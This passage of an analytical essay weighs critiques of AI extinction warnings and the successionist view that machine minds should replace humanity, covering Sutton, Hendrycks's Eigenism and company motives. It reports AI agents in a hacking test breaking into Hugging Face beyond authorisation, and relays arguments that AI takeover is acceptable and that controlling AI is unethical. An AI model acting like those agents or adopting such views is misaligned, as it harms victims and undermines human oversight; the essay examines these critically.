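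Motives can also differ within a company. Its chief executive may talk about extinction to impress investors while its researchers are frightened. Big Technology adds that employees who speak out can gain podcast appearances and book deals. None of these motives shows whether a warning is correct.

### What changed in 2026

Critics in 2023 usually contrasted present harms with speculative or long-term ones. That contrast became harder to maintain in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to an investigation by METR, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The harm to Hugging Face was immediate and did not depend on a future superintelligence.

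Warnings by people who build AI also became more specific about time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Irving (2026), until recently chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the overall chance at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

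Calling such a catastrophe "long-term" misdescribes what these people fear, even though its effects would last a very long time. Irving's case for pausing AI development doesn't depend on any assumption about the next million years, so most of AlgorithmWatch's objections to longtermism don't affect it, but the complaint about false precision does. Irving says the 50% isn't meant to be precise, and Big Technology calls all such percentages guesswork.

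Many critics repeated the charge of distraction after these events. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators. The *Los Angeles Times* column blames the companies for the hacking, because their staff encouraged the agents' behaviour and then failed to watch them. It also cites Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each relies on untestable assumptions. Vermeer and his colleagues studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but they thought anyone attempting it would face great obstacles.

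Other sceptics took the warnings more seriously. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, says in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but gives a plausible account of reckless thinking at two laboratories. The article also criticises left-leaning writers who dismissed the warnings reflexively.

### Which risks deserve the money

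The critics can answer that a forecast date doesn't settle priorities, because the probability matters too. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction within ten years would mean 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. If the true chance over the same period were one in a million, the figure would be 8,000. The best use of money also depends on how much of the risk it would remove, and nobody has measured that for extinction.

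Present harms, by contrast, certainly exist. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic points to damage in health care, education and war, and argues that exaggerated claims about AI's abilities encourage people to use it where it isn't ready. A hospital can count the patients a faulty system misdiagnosed and check whether a new rule reduces the number. Such measurements make it easier to spend money well, though a problem isn't more important just because it is easier to measure.

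More evidence about AI could narrow this disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI by guests on a popular podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect, and seldom about values. In one comparison, both speakers thought extinction unacceptable but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Guests on one podcast don't represent everyone, and AlgorithmWatch does disagree with longtermists about values, because it rejects trading basic rights for larger total benefits. But an AI that killed everyone would also violate their right to life, so people who put rights first can't dismiss the danger without judging how likely it is.

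Some rules would help with both kinds of risk. If companies had to report unauthorised actions by their agents and pay for the damage, victims such as Hugging Face would be better protected, and regulators would learn earlier about systems that escape control. AlgorithmWatch asks for this kind of accountability, and people who fear extinction could support it too. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats both concerns as part of one case against giving private companies so much power over the future. But a regulator with twenty inspectors would still have to divide them between AI laboratories and the hospitals and welfare offices that use AI.

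## The charge that hopes for a machine future guide AI developers

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that many people at AI companies are utilitarians who picture a universe of happy machines and might risk human extinction to get it. This would be a form of successionism, the view that machine minds replacing humanity would be acceptable or good.

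### The argument from utilitarianism

Hendrycks starts from total utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the largest possible sum of happiness minus suffering, whoever feels it. If AI systems were conscious, their happiness would count as much as ours. They might also get more happiness from each watt of power, and there could be far more of them than of us. Hendrycks thinks AI could become the "utility monster" that critics of utilitarianism have long imagined, a creature that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that utilitarians ought to give it everything.

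He cites a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom discuss such "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, although 0.01% of the ten trillion stars in Bostrom's 2003 estimate would be a billion stars. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee even that share. If voters decided to keep humans in charge of everything, utilitarians at an AI company might see this as locking in a poor future and release AI systems able to take control.

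Whether utilitarianism recommends this depends on how long the voters' decision would last. Suppose a future under human control would be worth a tenth as much as one full of happy machines. If the decision were permanent, a utilitarian should accept up to a 90% chance that the takeover produced nothing of value. If voters might change their minds after a century, waiting would lose at most a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. A utilitarian should then wait if waiting reduced the risk of a worthless machine future by more than one in ten million, provided nothing else destroyed humanity in the meantime. Bostrom put safety before speed for the same reason. Even a utilitarian who didn't mind losing humanity should fear a superintelligence with arbitrary goals, because it might produce no happiness.

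### Hendrycks's evidence about AI companies

The AI Frontiers article relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, of how common such views are in the industry. Critch thinks roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect machines to be morally better, and one in twenty because they expect machines to be fitter to survive. Hendrycks uses these estimates to argue that utilitarian thinking is more common among the leaders of AI companies, but the estimates are for AI professionals in general, and he mentions no survey behind them. People could also think AI will be wiser or kinder than humans without being utilitarians.

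Hendrycks also lists personal ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on its models' personality, was once married to William MacAskill. Ideas may reach a company through such ties, but the ties don't show whether anyone there would accept human extinction.

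Some of the evidence is more direct. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though he was comparing AI rule with rule by one person. Hendrycks links both men to Forethought, which doesn't build AI. He also mentions Michael Druggan, who welcomed machine successors in posts on X while working at Elon Musk's company xAI. Druggan then announced that his posts were the reason he no longer worked there. Hendrycks suspects that others agree with Druggan but keep quiet. That is possible, but silence would also be expected if hardly anyone agreed with him.

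He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, so he is predicting how they would choose in a dilemma nobody has faced. He still wants the US government to treat utilitarian influence as an "insider threat", and suggests the government could block that influence once AI research needs fewer people. That would penalise employees for holding an ethical theory before any of them had acted on it in the way he fears.

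### Successionists in their own words

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI through rewards, has openly stated the successionist view for years. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

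Sutton then described four great stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing minds by design. He thinks people should be proud of their part in this and can choose to see the machines as their offspring. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, Sutton calls AI the next big step in the universe's development and asks people to embrace it. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes his view that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He also objects to control on moral grounds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

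Daniel Faggella interviews researchers about what should follow humanity. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, he says the series explores posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". A machine that merely won a war against humans might not meet the condition of deserving to. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, understands Faggella to mean that people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once held similar beliefs, and he calls the people who hold them a growing but still small group.

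Some founders of AI companies have made similar remarks. Jacobin reports, second-hand, that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger program. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading, but Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards. In 2025 he had given a different reason for building AI. He said, in a remark quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, that AI was coming whatever he did and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

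Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley hope for a future of machine minds but reject AI successionism, because they hope to become those minds themselves rather than be replaced by separate machines. They would do this by merging with machines or uploading their brains, which Torres thinks would still end the human species.

### From "this is how evolution goes" to "this is good"

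Sutton's premises are plausible, but they don't make succession inevitable. If each of the four independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. His conclusion also includes augmented humans, so it doesn't imply that people will disappear.

Even an inevitable change can be bad. Everyone dies, but doctors still try to postpone death. Natural selection produced the smallpox virus as well as the human eye, and people did nothing wrong by eradicating smallpox. Four billion years of evolution can still lead to something terrible in the next century. As far as we know, nobody existed to benefit when dust formed stars. Sutton needs a standard such as happiness or knowledge to call the next stage an improvement, and the order of the stages doesn't supply one.

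Patel accepted all four premises and still objected. He said that nobody would willingly hand the future to Nazis just because they were fellow humans. He also said that Russians who disliked the tsar had good reason to ask what a revolution would bring before they joined it. Sutton replied that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. That is a reason to look for improvements, but it doesn't show that machine rule would be one.

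Sutton's other reply was that people disagree about the long-term future and will come into conflict if they try to control it, so they should concentrate on their own lives and families. This is a better argument, but it also counts against building a superintelligence, since a few companies would be choosing for everyone. He added that any change should be voluntary, which he called "a very important point". If he means that, people may refuse to be replaced, which conflicts with his advice not to resist.

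A successionist could instead argue that machines would live better lives than humans. That argument depends on machines having experiences. Martin Rees, who predicts machine successors, now doubts that they would.

### What developers say they want

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, explains why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of powerful AI. He dislikes leaders who talk like prophets bringing salvation, and he wants to avoid a "sci-fi" tone, giving uploaded minds and space exploration as examples. The benefits he describes are in health, mental health, poverty, peace and work, mostly within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving. He adds that his objection to the tone isn't a judgment about whether the more exotic technologies are possible. The essay therefore doesn't show how much he thinks about the distant future, and his leaving that future out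 doesn't support Hendrycks's charge.

Other statements count more clearly against the charge. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, OpenAI and Anthropic both set out to develop AI without a catastrophe. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that senior employees are generally the most worried. These people describe extinction as a disaster, even if happy machines might follow.

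Many longtermists also see an enormous future as a reason for caution. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, use their estimates of the number of future lives to argue for spending on AI safety. Knowing that an executive believes in a vast machine future is therefore not enough to predict whether she will speed up AI development or slow it down.

### The fear that AI never arrives

Some longtermists worry about the opposite outcome, in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. They argue that people may need it to settle other star systems and to prevent other disasters. Without it, humanity might stay on Earth until something killed everyone, and they would count such permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In Toby Newberry's scenarios, there are 10^14 future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and 10^45 if it settles the Milky Way and includes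 digital minds. By that measure, never building AI would be almost as bad as extinction.

But a ban on AI could last for thousands of years and still not be permanent. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year, it would last 10,000 years on average, which is only one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. Finnveden and colleagues argued that AGI itself would allow institutions to last for millions of years, so a world without it would probably struggle to keep a ban for that long.

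The more serious danger is that humanity dies out from some other cause while it waits for AI. A pause could still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than it added to this other risk. The danger of dying out first is a good reason for longtermists to want AI eventually, but only a weak reason to hurry.

### Caring about what continues us

As an alternative to utilitarianism, Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that people should care about others in proportion to how much of themselves those others carry on. An agent should try to maximise

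S = Σ c × w,

where *w* is the wellbeing of each being and *c* is its connectedness to the agent, from 0 to 1. Connectedness measures how much of the agent's pattern of memories, values and relationships the other being carries. An egoist gives herself a *c* of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same *c*.

Eigenism avoids the conclusion that happy machines should replace humanity by having beings that carry the same information share the credit for it. A trillion similar AI systems would therefore count for little more than a few of them, and adding them would reduce the credit of the people who already carried that information.

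Hendrycks's theory has strange results of its own. In his illustrative estimates, a person's connectedness is 0.577 to herself, 0.093 to her spouse, 0.070 to a close AI companion (if the AI is conscious), and about 0.007 to all 8.1 billion strangers combined. At equal levels of wellbeing, the AI companion would matter ten times as much to her as all those strangers. Hendrycks calls the figures rough, and he argues that people have stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them. He also wants public officials to serve their community's shared pattern instead of their own. Still, a theory meant to protect humanity from machines shouldn't give one machine so much more weight than billions of people.

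Hendrycks argues that information is lost each time people pass it on, so our connectedness to future beings declines over time, even without any pure time preference. On this view, we would have strong duties to our children and grandchildren, and a duty to pass on good institutions. But beings a million years from now would be moral strangers, and we needn't sacrifice much for them.

How much less the far future counts depends on how fast connectedness declines, which he doesn't estimate. If connectedness halves at regular intervals and wellbeing stays the same, the whole future is worth about 1.44 times as much as one such interval at the present level of connectedness.

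| Connectedness halves every | The whole future is worth | Share more than 1,000 years away | Share more than a million years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 36 years of the present | about one in a trillion | effectively zero |
| 100 years | 144 years | 0.1% | effectively zero |
| 1,000 years | 1,440 years | 50% | effectively zero |
| 10,000 years | 14,400 years | 93% | effectively zero |
| 1 million years | 1.44 million years | 99.9% | 50% |

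Hendrycks supports his claim of loss with the data processing inequality, a theorem that copying or processing a message can't add information about its source. But the theorem allows perfect copies, and the error correction that Finnveden and colleagues describe could keep a stored mind almost intact for a billion years. Hendrycks himself recommends archives from which later generations could restore people. The better such archives worked, the more the distant future would matter to an eigenist, and the more reason a ruler would have to lock in his own pattern.

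Under Eigenism, machines that inherited our culture could also count as our continuation, which brings the view closer to Sutton's talk of AI as our offspring. Hendrycks and Sutton would still disagree about control, because Hendrycks would restrict the autonomy of AI systems until they became part of human society.

### The evidence about company decisions

Nobody has publicly traced a major decision at an AI company to a wish for machine successors, and other motives explain the race to build AI well enough. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that developers expect somebody else to build AI if they don't, and that they want to make a lot of money. He added that some also want AI to replace humanity. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports that Anthropic is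 preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The company says slowing down could make everyone less safe if less careful rivals caught up.

Amodei has also asked the industry to slow down. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) describes Amodei's September call for companies and countries to "pace" frontier AI development with more outside observers. Someone who wanted machines to replace humanity quickly would probably not ask for this, though a leading company may also gain if its rivals slow down.

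Resignation may influence developers more than enthusiasm does. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule people permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no way to stop it and feared death more. This is only one person's remark, but if many of his colleagues think the same way, they might do little to keep humans in control even though none of them wants machines to take over.

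A survey could test Critch's estimate. If researchers anonymously asked 1,000 randomly chosen employees whether they would accept human extinction for the sake of happy machines, and nearly all of them answered, the result would be accurate to within about two percentage points. Researchers would need to survey executives separately, because there are few of them and they make the decisions. To show that such beliefs affect what companies do, investigators would also need internal messages or board minutes about particular decisions. The most useful evidence would come from cases where profit and a wish for machine successors favor different choices, such as a company giving up sales so that its AI systems could refuse human control.
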